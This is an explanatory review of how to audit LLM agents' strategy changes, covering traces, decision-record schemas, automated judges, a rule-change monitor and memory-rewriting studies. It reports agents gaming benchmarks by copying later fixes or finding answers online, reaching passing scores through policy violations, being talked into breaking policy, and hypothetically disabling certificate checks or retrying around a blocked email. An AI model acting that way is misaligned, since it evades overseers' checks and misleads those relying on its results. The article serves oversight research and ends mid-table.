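# Auditing the decisions of LLM agents: structured trails, ReAct traces and the reliability of expert and automated judges

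## What an audit of an agent's decisions must establish

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task over many steps by calling software tools and reading what they return. Agents now change code, answer customers and draft legal documents with limited human input. During a long task, an agent may switch to a different hypothesis or plan because a test failed, a search found nothing or a user sent a new instruction. An audit of the agent's decisions tries to establish afterwards, from evidence, why it made such a strategy change and what resulted.

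### Agents, traces and judges

In an invented example, 12% of a web shop's payments fail, and the shop's operator asks an agent to find out why. The agent's first hypothesis is an overloaded database, but it measures the query times and they are normal. It then reads the error log and finds an expired certificate, the file a server uses to prove its identity when it opens an encrypted connection. The agent therefore drops the database hypothesis, renews the certificate and measures the failure rate again, which has fallen to 0.3%.

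The trace of this run is a chronological record of the text the model wrote, its tool calls, their results and any errors. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use "log" more broadly, to cover the inputs (task instructions, system prompt, available tools), the execution, and the outputs, including the grader's decision. The inputs are easy to lose because they come from the task, the model's provider and the scaffold (the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and feedback). An auditor who has only the execution may not know what instructions the agent was given.

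In a ReAct agent, one model alternates thought, action and observation in a single growing text. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) starts from an agent that receives an observation at each step and chooses an action from a set *A*, based on its context, which is everything it has observed and done so far. The paper then enlarges the set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. Choosing from *L* produces a thought, which is added to the context for later steps to use. A thought doesn't affect the outside world or return an observation. For question answering, a thought precedes every action. For longer tasks, such as finding objects in a simulated house, the model decides when to write a thought, so it may change strategy without writing one.

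In one example from Yao and colleagues, the agent must find the elevation range of the area into which the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends. A lookup shows that the area is the High Plains, but a search for "High Plains" returns a notice that the name refers to one of two regions. The next thought is that the agent should search for "High Plains (United States)" instead, and that page gives 1,800 to 7,000 feet. Yao and colleagues also print the run without the thoughts. A reader can still guess why the second search follows the first, because the ambiguity is visible in the first result. However, the researchers wrote this trace by hand for the agent to imitate, so the thoughts fit the actions by design. In a live run, the model writes the thoughts itself, and nothing guarantees that they fit its actions.

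Traces can run to thousands of steps, and human reviewers are slow and expensive, so evaluators often have another language model read the traces. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents this automated judge as a function, *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is what is being evaluated, *C* is the accompanying context, such as a rubric, and *ŷ* is the verdict, which can be a score, a preference or a critique. For the payment run, *x* would be the trace, *C* might include the question of whether the agent had evidence against the database hypothesis before dropping it, and *ŷ* might be a score of 4 out of 5 with a one-sentence explanation.

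Such a judge sees only *x* and *C*. If the trace contains a message that the renewal succeeded but the server still presents the old certificate, the judge cannot detect the mismatch by reading carefully. You et al. use the term Agent-as-a-Judge only for an evaluator that carries out real checks, such as connecting to the server and inspecting the certificate, and uses the results in its verdict. Polling several copies of a judge for an overall score does not qualify. They compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains, but those benchmarks mostly test preferences between answers and do little to measure how well a judge finds missing evidence.

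### Accountability, auditability and auditing

A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later the recipient complains that the email revealed private information. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to distinguish three terms. Accountability is the goal, and a system reaches it when an auditor can determine whether the system followed policy and who or what was responsible for any violation. Auditability is the property of producing, preserving and exposing enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is the process of reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

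Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, because missing information can prevent an auditor from determining whether the agent followed the rules. If a log records that the agent called a database but omits the query and the returned data, the action is, in their terms, covered but not recoverable. If the log contains the database query and the email in full but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier email and that a person approved the second attempt, the auditor cannot tell a clean run from a retry that got around the rules. When a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, compliance is undecidable, and logging more events in the same format does not change that.

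Nian and colleagues offer less evidence on whether this works in practice. They built a gate that inspects each tool call before it runs and signs a record of it. The gate added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, so good records need not slow an agent much. But they tested only tools from their own group and did not carry out a complete audit of any deployed system. Their framework is also built around actions, such as tool calls, file operations and approvals. An auditor of strategy changes wants the reasons between those actions too, which are harder to obtain.

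An audit also needs a specific claim to test. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, call a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The audit can then find the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these things. A better claim for the payment run would be that the agent abandoned a hypothesis only after a tool had returned a result that counted against it, with the tools' own logs as the evidence.

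An audit differs from an explanation, which is an account of why the agent acted, often supplied by the agent itself. An auditor treats that account as another claim to check. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) want agents to record their intent at every step, but they concede that such records are self-reports that may rationalize a decision after the fact. Even a complete set of records leaves some questions unanswered. In an example that Zhao and colleagues constructed for teaching, a log shows that a user confirmed an email, but an auditor cannot tell from it what the user understood or intended.

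### What a pass or fail score leaves out

A performance score measures only whether the task came out right. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) says that OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, scores the end state "without considering how the agent arrived at the final state". The payment agent would pass such a test because failures fell from 12% to 0.3%. An agent that had switched off certificate checking altogether would also pass, because the payments would go through, but they would be open to interception.

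Kirgis and colleagues argue for reading logs because people draw three inferences from a benchmark score: that the agent has the capability being tested, that the capability will carry over to real work, and that the agent is safe to deploy. Each can be wrong without changing the score. Agents have copied bug fixes from a code repository's later history and found the answers to security puzzles on blogs, which makes them look more capable than they are. Scaffold faults can make agents look less capable than they are. In one security evaluation, researchers raised performance by 10% just by installing Python packages that the default setup lacked. The score also may not reflect harm, since a coding agent that fails through a syntax error gets the same zero as one that fails by deleting a branch of the repository.

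Their case study is τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent serves a simulated airline customer under a written policy. They examined runs from 13 models, using two automated judges to flag tasks that might be faulty and then checking each task by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5, the chance that an agent solves a task in all five of five attempts, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

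The average doubled because the agents had almost never solved the faulty tasks consistently. They consistently solved about ten of the original 50 tasks, and about ten of the 25 left after the faulty ones were removed. The argument therefore depends on the manual finding that the removed tasks were faulty. A separate manual check by a group at Amazon agreed with that finding on 41 of the 50 tasks.

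A second result, more directly relevant to deployment, comes from 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, but the customer persuaded GPT-4 Turbo to violate the policy about four times as often.

Other studies also found violations in runs with passing scores. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a correct end state reached through procedural violations. By its criteria, 76% of a Mistral model's successes on retail tasks and 78% on airline tasks were corrupt, compared with about 27% for GPT-5. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet traces with a perfect score on the related benchmark τ² contained at least one violation.

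Given these rates, a pass is weak evidence that the agent followed proper procedure, but the rates do not measure harm. *Beyond Task Completion* counts a success as corrupt if it falls short on any of six criteria. In the Claude traces, a large share of the violations came from writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but which need not affect the result.

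Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-made benchmark's logs need to be read, because evaluators cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. Outcomes alone are not enough, they argue, because a benchmark exists to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success by luck or by loophole is a poor predictor. They also argue that looking for a specified behaviour in a finished log is far easier than acting well over thousands of steps, in response to the worry that language models used to read the logs may be unreliable evaluators themselves.

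Their data only partly support this. Of the 25 tasks that people had found faulty, GPT-5 caught 23 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24, but GPT-5 also flagged 12 sound tasks and Claude flagged nine. Judges with this record are good at listing tasks that may be faulty, but a person still has to check the list.

### Four questions about a strategy change

When an agent changes strategy, an auditor wants to know what information the agent had at the time, what prompted the change, whether that justified it, and what followed. The easiest record to consult is a list of tool calls, which gives the name and arguments of each call in order.

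| Question | Answer in the payment run | What a plain list of calls offers |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent know? | Query times were normal and a certificate had expired | Where the agent looked, but not what it found |
| What prompted the change? | Apparently the expired certificate | Only the order of the calls |
| Did that warrant the change? | Yes, if the expired certificate could cause these failures | Nothing |
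| What followed? | Failures fell from 12% to 0.3% | That the agent measured again, but not the figure |

Adding the results to the list helps a good deal, because the auditor can then read the query times, the log entry and the final failure rate. But "what the agent knew" means all the text in the model's context at that step, including instructions and anything retrieved from memory, and excludes what the auditor has learned since. An agent may have decided reasonably if it abandoned a sound hypothesis because of misleading evidence, and may have decided unreasonably even if it found the right repair by chance.

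An auditor cannot tell from the results alone what prompted the change. Vispute and Kadam describe two runs in which an agent investigates database connection failures. In both, it checks the listener, the process that accepts incoming connections, and the calls and results are identical. In one run it does so because it is following a plan to check the infrastructure layer by layer, and in the other because a code in the error message points to the listener. Similarly, the payment agent might have renewed the certificate because of the log entry, or because renewal was the next item on a standard checklist. A ReAct thought may include a reason, but that reason could be wrong, and checking it requires a test such as rerunning the step without the supposed trigger.

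Whether the trigger caused the change and whether it justified the change are separate questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust* that, for agents in general, a tool output can influence a decision without justifying it, and a false item in memory can cause an action without supporting it. If the payment agent had turned to the certificate because of a harmless warning in the log, the auditor would have found what triggered the change but no justification for it. Judging the justification requires knowing how payments fail. For example, normal query times are evidence against an overloaded database, but they aren't by themselves evidence of a certificate problem.

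A list with results shows the fall to 0.3%, but not that the renewal caused it, since an outage at the payment provider might have ended in the same minutes. To rule out that explanation, the auditor would need another observation, such as whether the certificate errors stopped when the new certificate was installed.

A full trace may already contain much of what the auditor wants. Vispute and Kadam point out that when the model states a reason for changing its plan, the reason is usually in free text and worded differently in every run. A reader can therefore find it in a single trace but can't look it up across a thousand.

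## Writing a record of each strategy change

If an agent, or the software around it, writes a separate record each time the agent changes strategy, the agent's reasons become searchable across many runs. Each record links the trigger, the change and the outcome to where they appear in the trace, and together the records form a structured trail. Someone must first decide which events to record.

### What counts as a strategy change

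An agent changes strategy when it drops or alters its working hypothesis or plan, rather than taking the next step of the same plan. In the database investigation that Vispute and Kadam describe, the agent plans to check DNS (the directory that turns names into network addresses), then the listeners, then the network, then recent changes. When it finds DNS healthy and moves on to the listeners, it has ruled out a cause but is still following the plan. It changes strategy when it discovers that one of three machines has no working listener, drops the remaining checks and investigates that machine. A reader who had not seen the original plan might have counted both events as strategy changes, or neither.

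The simplest rule is to have the agent declare its own changes, since this takes only an instruction in the prompt and the agent has its plan at hand. However, this rule misses unannounced changes and encourages empty announcements. Vispute and Kadam warn that an agent may fill in the required fields with plausible text that has little content, and that prompts for structured reasoning may produce more words without more insight.

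Alternatively, a separate monitor can watch the run and record a change when it detects one. The monitor in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) looks only for cases where a rule that used to work has stopped working. Its entry includes the step number even if the agent writes nothing about the change. But a monitor detects only the kinds of change its designers specified. This one would miss the payment agent's switch from the database to the certificate, because no established rule had failed. It also fires at most once per run, so it would not record a second change of the same kind.

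Finally, a person or a program can mark the changes after the run. *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) uses a program that divides each trace into five phases: orientation, implementation, validation, debugging and finalization. It then aligns two runs of the same task, one with an added skill (a package of instructions for the agent) and one without, and writes a "divergence record" wherever the actions differ. On 49 coding tasks, the skills raised the average pass rate by only 0.3 percentage points, but the audit found 522 instances of their influence on the agent's behaviour, so it can detect many effects that don't show up in the score. However, an agent can change its hypothesis without changing phase. The payment agent, for example, would be debugging both before and after it gave up on the database. Marking changes after the run also can't recover reasons that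 weren't recorded at the time.

A sensible arrangement is for the agent to declare its changes and for a person to read a sample of traces for undeclared ones. The number of undeclared changes in the sample then gives an estimate of how complete the trail is.

### The fields of a record

A record begins with the earlier plan, in enough detail to show what the agent gave up. "Investigate the payment failures" is too broad, because it covers everything the payment agent did and no later step could count as a change of plan. A plan such as "test whether the database is overloaded" is specific enough that the agent could abandon it.

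The trigger is the observation, failure or instruction that the record gives as the reason for the change. The record needs to point to the step where the trigger appears and preferably quote the exact text, because "a problem with the certificate" could mean an expiry date or a harmless warning. Several observations may bear on one change. Wang and colleagues want traces to label such links with relations such as "support", "contradict" and "invalidate". An auditor can then check each link separately. Finding out whether the stated trigger caused the change requires other tests.

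The alternatives the agent considered show whether it compared several explanations or took the first one it found. Since an agent can easily invent alternatives afterwards, the record should point to the evidence that ruled out each one, or note that nothing did.

The agent should write down the result it expects from the new plan before acting, because almost any result can look expected in hindsight. The expected result should also distinguish the new hypothesis from its rivals. For example, the payment agent should predict that the failure rate will fall and the certificate errors will stop, because the failure rate could also fall if an outage at the payment provider ended.

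The observed outcome needs a value, a measurement method and a pointer. The field should allow "not checked", since a blank could mean either that the agent did not check or that it checked and failed to record the result. The outcome arrives later than the rest of the record, so the agent adds it in a second stage without editing what it wrote before.

The timestamps on both entries show whether the agent wrote the expectation before it knew the result. They also let an auditor match the record with logs from other systems. The model and prompt versions matter because a change in either can alter how an agent reacts to the same evidence. Vispute and Kadam store them once per run, which is enough unless the operator switches models mid-run.

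The table below gives two invented records of the payment agent's strategy change. The step numbers, times and version numbers are also invented.

| Field | Complete record | Defective record |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier plan | Test whether an overloaded database is causing the failures | Investigate the payment failures |
| Trigger | Step 7: error log shows an expired certificate (supports the new hypothesis). Step 4: query times are normal (contradicts the old one) | The logs looked suspicious |
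| Alternatives considered | Outage at the payment provider: not ruled out | None |
| New plan | Renew the certificate and measure the failure rate again | Fix the certificate |
| Expected result | Under 1% of payments fail in the next ten minutes, and certificate errors stop | Payments should improve |
| Observed outcome | Step 12: 0.3% failed over ten minutes. Certificate errors: not checked | Resolved |
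| Time | Change at 14:06, outcome added at 14:21 | 14:25 |
| Model and prompt | Model version 3.1, prompt version 12 | Model version 3.1 |

With the defective record, an auditor would have to search the whole log for the line that looked suspicious. "Resolved" may mean that the agent measured the failure rate, or only that the renewal command returned no error. The agent also wrote the entire record at 14:25, after finishing the work, so its expected result was not a prediction.

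A program that only checks for empty fields would accept both records. It could catch more by checking that every pointer leads to a real step, that any quoted text appears in that step, and that the outcome comes from a step after the change. The complete record would pass these checks, but it also states that the agent neither ruled out a provider outage nor looked for further certificate errors, so an auditor would know to check both next.

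### Three published schemas

Wang and colleagues found no common schema for agent traces, and few that cover reasoning, tool calls, memory and changes to outside systems together. Three proposals from 2026 each cover part of the record described above.

Vispute and Kadam's Agent Execution Record comes closest to treating a strategy change as an event of its own. The agent records each run in five files. The envelope identifies the task, the agent and the authority it acts under, and the other four hold the plans, the steps, the final verdict, and metadata such as duration and cost. Each step contains the tool calls and three short statements from the agent: its intent, what it concluded from the result, and how that affects what it will do next.

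When the agent changes its plan, it adds an entry to the plans file. In the database investigation, this entry, version 2, includes a reference to the version it supersedes, a rationale, a list of intended steps and a "revision trigger" that points to step 2. At step 2, the auditor finds the tool output showing that the listener was missing, along with the agent's comment that this was the proximate cause of the failures but not the root cause. The agent later finds that the machine had run out of memory.

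The plan entry has no field for an expected result or an outcome, so an auditor has to work out whether the new plan succeeded. Each step includes its plan number, which lets the auditor collect the steps taken under version 2 and compare them with the verdict.

The verdict lists the rejected alternatives, each with a pointer to the step that ruled it out. In the example, one of these pointers lets a reader catch a mistake that would otherwise have looked like a finding. The verdict rejects a network partition (a break in the connections between machines) and cites step 1 as showing "all nodes reachable". But step 1 was a DNS lookup, which returned three addresses without contacting the machines. The listener check in step 2 would have been better evidence.

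Vispute and Kadam have tried the format on a working agent that diagnoses faults, but have only outlined an evaluation. Part of it would test whether the records of 20 incidents contain the answers to questions such as why the plan changed.

*TRACE* (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence; Chang and Chang, 2026) builds its schema around claims. Its main rule forbids a system from making a lasting change, such as storing a memory or approving a plan, without a record that gives a verdict on the claim behind the change. The verdict can be to accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject the claim. The record also lists the evidence, the failed checks, what is missing and what would repair the gap.

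They illustrate this with an invented flood rescue. Four residents are waiting, and a planning system proposes sending a boat through a short northern channel. A prediction model gives the plan a 0.92 chance of success but also flags the situation as unlike those it was built for. The claim that the channel is passable therefore fails a check, and its record gets the verdict "defer". The missing item is a current view of the channel, and the repair is to send a drone. After the drone finds debris, the claim is marked as rejected in a new version of the record, linked to the old one, and another record supports a longer southern route.

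An auditor can tell from these records why the boat did not go north. But no field in the example links the northern plan to the southern one, so the auditor has to piece together the strategy change from several claims. The schema's main additions to a trail are two fields, one for missing evidence and one for repair. In the payment record, they would contain the unchecked certificate errors and an instruction to read the log again. The schema also separates the verdict from the decision. Software that acts on a record writes its action back into it, so an auditor can see whether the system followed a "defer" verdict.

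Chang and Chang report no experiment, and they chose the numbers in the rescue example to illustrate the format. They acknowledge that the checks test only whether the fields are consistent, so an agent that fabricates evidence can pass them all. They propose testing the schema by running two identical agents and requiring only one to justify each new memory with a record. They would regard the schema as "an archive, not an instrument" if that agent did not make fewer errors than the other.

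In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) treat the plans, drafts, datasets and claims that a research agent produces as artifacts, each with its own identifier. The system logs every event that derives one artifact from another. In their example of a plan revision, one agent reports a failed experiment, another writes a review, and a person changes the priorities. The revision event then derives the second plan from the first and lists earlier records as context.

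This format has a clear place for triggers from outside the agent, such as human instructions. Yin and colleagues note that a revision can follow from an instruction and still violate a constraint the person wanted to keep, so an auditor has to check the new plan against the instruction itself. The format is weaker at identifying which trigger mattered. Yin and colleagues describe the plan change as having "a visible cause", but under their own rules, referring to context does not imply derivation from it. If a revision lists both a failed experiment and a human command, the auditor cannot tell from the record alone which of them mattered.

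The format records outcomes better than the Agent Execution Record does. It ties each evaluator's result to a particular version of a plan and records the evaluator's identity and version. If a later evaluator disagrees, the log keeps both results. Yin and colleagues have not yet tested whether any of this helps reviewers. They think the hardest open question is which artifacts are important enough to log, which is similar to deciding what counts as a strategy change.

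| Part of the record | Agent Execution Record | TRACE | Artifact-centered log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier plan | Number of the superseded plan | Earlier version of the claim | Parent plan |
| Trigger | Pointer to one step | Evidence for or against the claim | Earlier records listed as context |
| Alternatives | In the final verdict | Counter-reasons and other explanations | Other artifacts, if logged |
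| Expected result | No field | No separate field | No field |
| Outcome | Later steps and the verdict | Later versions and actions taken | Evaluator's result, attached to the plan |
| Model and prompt | Once per run | Writer and policy versions | Agent version, listed as context |

None of the three has a separate field for the expected result, which would let an auditor compare the outcome with what was expected instead of judging it in hindsight. For a single agent, the simplest solution is probably to add an expected result and an outcome to the plan entry of the Agent Execution Record.

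### A monitor that marks the moment of change

Alderete and colleagues tested their monitor on a puzzle adapted from research on how children learn about causes. An agent has five objects and a detector that lights up when the right ones are on it. The agent places and removes objects to work out which ones matter and whether they must all be present or any one is enough. In the main version, the rule changes without warning after a set number of successes, and the instructions do not mention that it can. For example, objects A and B together might light the detector three times, after which it responds only to C.

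The researchers compared three agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic agent had only the task description. The second agent also had a "context graph", which guided it through four stages: testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating hypotheses and verifying an answer. The third agent had the graph and four monitors, including one for rule changes.

The rule-change monitor starts once the agent has taken ten steps. From then on, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives a summary of the exploration and the last five messages, each cut to 300 characters. It returns a score from 0 to 10 for how clearly a rule that had worked consistently has stopped working. If the score is 6 or higher, the monitor adds a stage for investigating rule changes to the graph and tells the agent that the rule appears to have changed. The trace records the step at which this happened and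 the evidence behind it.

Across five sets of runs, the rule changed in 157 of the monitored agent's episodes. The monitor fired 136 times, and the agent then gave the correct new rule in 132 of those cases. The agent never gave the correct new rule in an episode where the monitor had not fired. Alderete and colleagues therefore report a sensitivity of 100%, the share of successful adaptations that followed a firing, and a positive predictive value of 97.1%, the share of firings that preceded a successful adaptation.

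Sensitivity normally means the share of rule changes that the monitor caught, which is 136 of 157, or 87%. That figure slightly understates the monitor's performance, because in most of the other 21 episodes the agent submitted its answer before seeing the new rule in effect. Still, the reported 100% covers only successful episodes.

Agents without monitors also adapted, although Alderete and colleagues call the monitor's firing a necessary condition for adaptation. The monitor did fire first in every successful episode of the monitored agent. In episodes where the new rule was easy and the agent kept testing after the change, the basic agent succeeded in 79 of 81, the agent with only the graph in 74 of 75, and the monitored agent in 94 of 96. With a harder rule that required three objects, the success rates were 73.3%, 93.9% and 95.3%.

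The perfect sensitivity has a simpler explanation. When a combination that has worked several times suddenly fails, the failure can trigger the monitor and also prompt the agent to look for a new rule. Both could happen even if the monitor's message had no effect. The researchers could have checked this by letting the monitor fire in every episode while withholding its message in a random half of them, but they did not report such a test.

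The comparison between agents is better evidence that the monitors had an effect. With the harder rule, the agent that had only the graph submitted its old answer right after the switch in 14 of 50 episodes, compared with 3 of 50 for the monitored agent. In episodes where they kept testing, the two agents were almost equally accurate. The monitors thus seem to have stopped the agent from answering too early, without making it better at finding the new rule.

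The monitors appear to have made the agent explore for longer before there was any rule change to detect, so even that benefit may not come from detecting changes. In another set of runs, the rule changed only after five successes. The monitored agent got that far in 27 of 50 episodes, compared with nine for the agent with only the graph and three for the basic agent.

The firing is still useful to an auditor because it marks a specific step. Alderete and colleagues point out that the basic agent may drift towards the right answer over many messages, with no single event that marks the change. But the firing records Haiku's judgement of the agent's recent messages, not the agent's reason for changing course. The agent also received a message about the rule change, which may have prompted the new strategy. A trail should therefore list both the failed combination and the monitor's message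 as possible triggers.

The results also come from one model family and an artificial puzzle, and the team refined the monitors and the puzzle together over many runs. In a version of the puzzle where the detector worked only 70% of the time, a different monitor identified the inconsistency in 77% of episodes, but the agent performed no better than it did without the monitor.

### When a model keeps rewriting its records

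Agents can also use records of past strategy changes to do better on later tasks. Many systems have a language model condense earlier runs into written lessons and revise those lessons after new runs. If the revised lessons replace the original records, an auditor loses the evidence of what the agent knew at the time, and the agent may also perform worse.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested repeated memory updates on puzzles in which a model has to infer how one coloured grid turns into another. They chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions to those puzzles, updating the lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the puzzles. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle.

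The puzzles were selected from those the model had already solved, so some decline on a repeat attempt might be due to chance. A larger test makes this less likely. Over ten complete runs on 33 puzzles, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of updates.

More capable models had the same problem. When Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent manage its own memory, all four models they tried improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and ended at 48%. The other two ended at or below where they had started.

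To find out which part of the updating does the damage, they restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it revised its lessons.

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the earlier ones hidden | 70.0% |
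| Keep the original runs and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing lessons in place is the most damaging step, but judging by their figures, reading old lessons while writing new ones seems to do about as much harm. Banning edits while still allowing deletions gained 20.8 percentage points, and hiding the earlier lessons from a model that could only add new ones gained 20. Either way, the original runs were more useful than any set of lessons drawn from them.

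They also found that lessons lose the conditions under which they apply. In the payment example, the record might lose its trigger field, the expired certificate that made renewal reasonable, and become "when payments fail, renew the certificate". An agent that followed this lesson during a database overload would waste time on a healthy certificate.

Failed attempts carry a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues list "phantom strategies from failed attempts" among the kinds of faulty lesson they found. An outcome field at least marks the attempt as a failure, but a summary that keeps the new plan and omits the outcome can turn the failed plan into a recommendation.

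*Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes corrections to misleading health posts. After each correction, a language model rates the whole run as unsatisfactory, satisfactory or excellent. After an unsatisfactory run, the system adds lessons about what to avoid to its memory, without rewriting the old ones. Each lesson has a "trigger" field, which describes the situation in which the agent should retrieve the lesson, not the reason for an earlier change of plan. The method depends on the judge, since a bad run rated excellent would still become an example to follow.

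The evidence from Zhang and colleagues is about how well agents solve tasks, not how accurately an auditor can reconstruct their decisions, but it still supports keeping the audit trail separate from any lessons drawn from it. The trail should hold the original records, with corrections and outcomes added as new entries. Lessons should be stored elsewhere, with links to the records they came from.

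## Capturing records during the run and reconstructing them afterwards

A trail is easiest to trust when the agent, or the software around it, writes each record during the run, because the record then shows what the agent stated before it knew the outcome. However, this requires changes to the agent's prompt and software, which may change how the agent behaves. Many agents keep only an ordinary trace, so anyone who wants a structured trail has to build it afterwards. Reconstruction works on agents that nobody prepared for an audit, but it can only use what the trace contains.

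### Whether saved states contain the reasons

Vispute and Kadam argue for recording an agent's reasoning during the run. Many agent frameworks save the agent's state after every step so that an interrupted run can resume. Vispute and Kadam define the state saved at step *k* as *S*ₖ = (*M*ₖ, *C*ₖ, *T*ₖ), where *M*ₖ is the messages so far, *C*ₖ is the framework's own variables, and *T*ₖ is the tool calls with their results. The reasoning they want to preserve, *R*ₖ, consists of the agent's three statements in the Agent Execution Record for that step and the version of the plan it was following. They claim that, in general, nobody can faithfully rebuild *R* from *S* in a fixed format that allows comparison across runs.

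They give three reasons. Different intents can produce identical calls, as in the two listener checks described earlier. A tool's output also doesn't include the agent's interpretation of it, such as the conclusion from "no listener" that the missing listener explains the users' failed connections. Finally, the model may not write down how a finding changes its strategy, or may word it differently in every run.

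This claim is weaker than it may seem. Vispute and Kadam assume that the saved state includes everything the model wrote and accept that a program could often extract reasons from that text. They expect this extraction to be fragile but did not test it. Only the first reason is about information that may be missing altogether, and it also applies to records written during the run, because those are self-reports. The other two are mainly about the difficulty of extracting information reliably from the text, so an experiment could show how serious they are.

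### Rebuilding a report from the trace

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with a system that turns a finished trace into a structured report, and then turns the report into a short explanation for readers without technical training.

A program first converts the trace into a standard sequence of steps, keeping what the agent sent to a tool separate from what the tool returned. A language model then splits the user's goal into requirements that an auditor could check one at a time. In the payment example, the requirements might be to find the cause, fix it and confirm the fix.

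In the next stage, extraction, the model proposes whether the agent was treating each requirement as settled at each step and what evidence the agent had, with pointers to the trace. The model infers whether the agent was treating a requirement as settled from the agent's next action. For example, if the payment agent renews the certificate, it is acting as though it has found the cause. Evidence is internal if it comes from the agent's own text and external if it comes from a tool or another part of the environment.

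In the validation stage, rule-based code checks these proposals. It discards any commitment that doesn't point to the next action, and any evidence that points to a missing observation or the wrong kind of source. An optional check tests whether the cited text shows that the agent met the requirement.

Reconciliation also uses fixed rules. The commitment, the internal evidence and the external evidence can each be present or absent, and each of the eight combinations has a label. In four of them, the agent's behaviour fits the evidence. In the other four, the agent either treats a requirement as settled without any evidence, which the system labels "ungrounded", or has internal evidence, external evidence or both and still treats the requirement as open. If the payment agent had renewed the certificate before it read the error log, the report would probably have marked the cause as ungrounded.

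These labels can help an auditor find actions that lacked support, but don't mark strategy changes. In the experiments, the system derived every requirement from the user's question at the start. When the payment agent drops its database hypothesis, the requirement to find the cause stays open, so the change would have no entry of its own.

Vineis and colleagues applied the system to 548 traces. Most came from two agents of their own, a ReAct agent and one that plans, acts and reflects in separate stages. Each agent answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 100 from HotpotQA, where each answer draws on several documents. The other 116 traces came from TRAIL, a public collection of agent runs on the same GAIA questions.

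For comparison, they asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model their system used, to fill in the whole report from a single prompt and, separately, to write an explanation directly from the trace. Each method had up to 20 attempts per trace. Their system never failed, while the single prompt produced no report for 14 traces and the direct method produced no explanation for 99, some of which were too long for the model's input limit.

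### What the faithfulness score measures

To measure accuracy, human annotators built reference reports for 32 of the traces, which came from 12 questions. The score is the share of the reference's entries that the generated report reproduces, where an entry is one requirement at one step:

faithfulness = Σₜ (entries matched at step *t*) / Σₜ (entries in the reference at step *t*)

The system's reports averaged 0.816 and the single-prompt reports averaged 0.061. About three-quarters of the single-prompt reports scored zero.

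The metric is strict because it gives no partial credit for an entry. The report must include the requirement, classify the agent's commitment and both kinds of evidence correctly, cite the right supporting text, and give the right label and the right change from the previous step. If an entry had five independent parts and a report got each one right 60% of the time, the report would score only about 0.08. The score of 0.061 therefore means that an auditor could rarely rely on a complete entry in the single-prompt reports, not that 94% of their statements were false.

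The 0.816 also needs some caution because only one person annotated each trace, and Vineis and colleagues do not report any measure of agreement between annotators. The average was 0.904 for the ReAct agent but 0.644 for the TRAIL traces, which consist mostly of the agent's internal reasoning and don't show explicit calls to external tools. The single prompt was also given the entire trace at once, whereas the system worked step by step, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from validation.

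Even so, the result counts against part of Vispute and Kadam's argument. Ordinary traces from three agents contained enough information for a program to build comparable reports, although the poor single-prompt scores support their warning that extraction can be fragile. Their point about intent still stands, because the system records that the agent acted as though a requirement was settled but doesn't try to recover why. Two runs with the same calls and no written reasons would produce reports that look the same.

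### How people and an automated judge rated the explanations

Human raters found the explanations based on the system's reports more faithful to the trace than the direct ones in 20 of 26 pairs, and less faithful in none. Many of the direct explanations seemed complete but were wrong. The raters approved 73% of them for exhaustiveness (covering the essential information) but gave 46% the lowest rating for faithfulness.

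In a third condition, the model wrote explanations from the single-prompt reports. The raters judged 90% of these faithful to the report but only 48% exhaustive. Because the explanations were based on the reports, even the faithful ones described the run poorly where the report did.

Vineis and colleagues also wanted to rate far more explanations than people could read, so they used another model, Muse Spark 1.2, as an automated judge. They first compared its ratings with the human ones on 86 explanations. Every measure in the table below treats ratings as approval or rejection, except weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones.

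| Criterion | Rejected by people | Of these, also rejected by the judge | Raw agreement | Weighted kappa |
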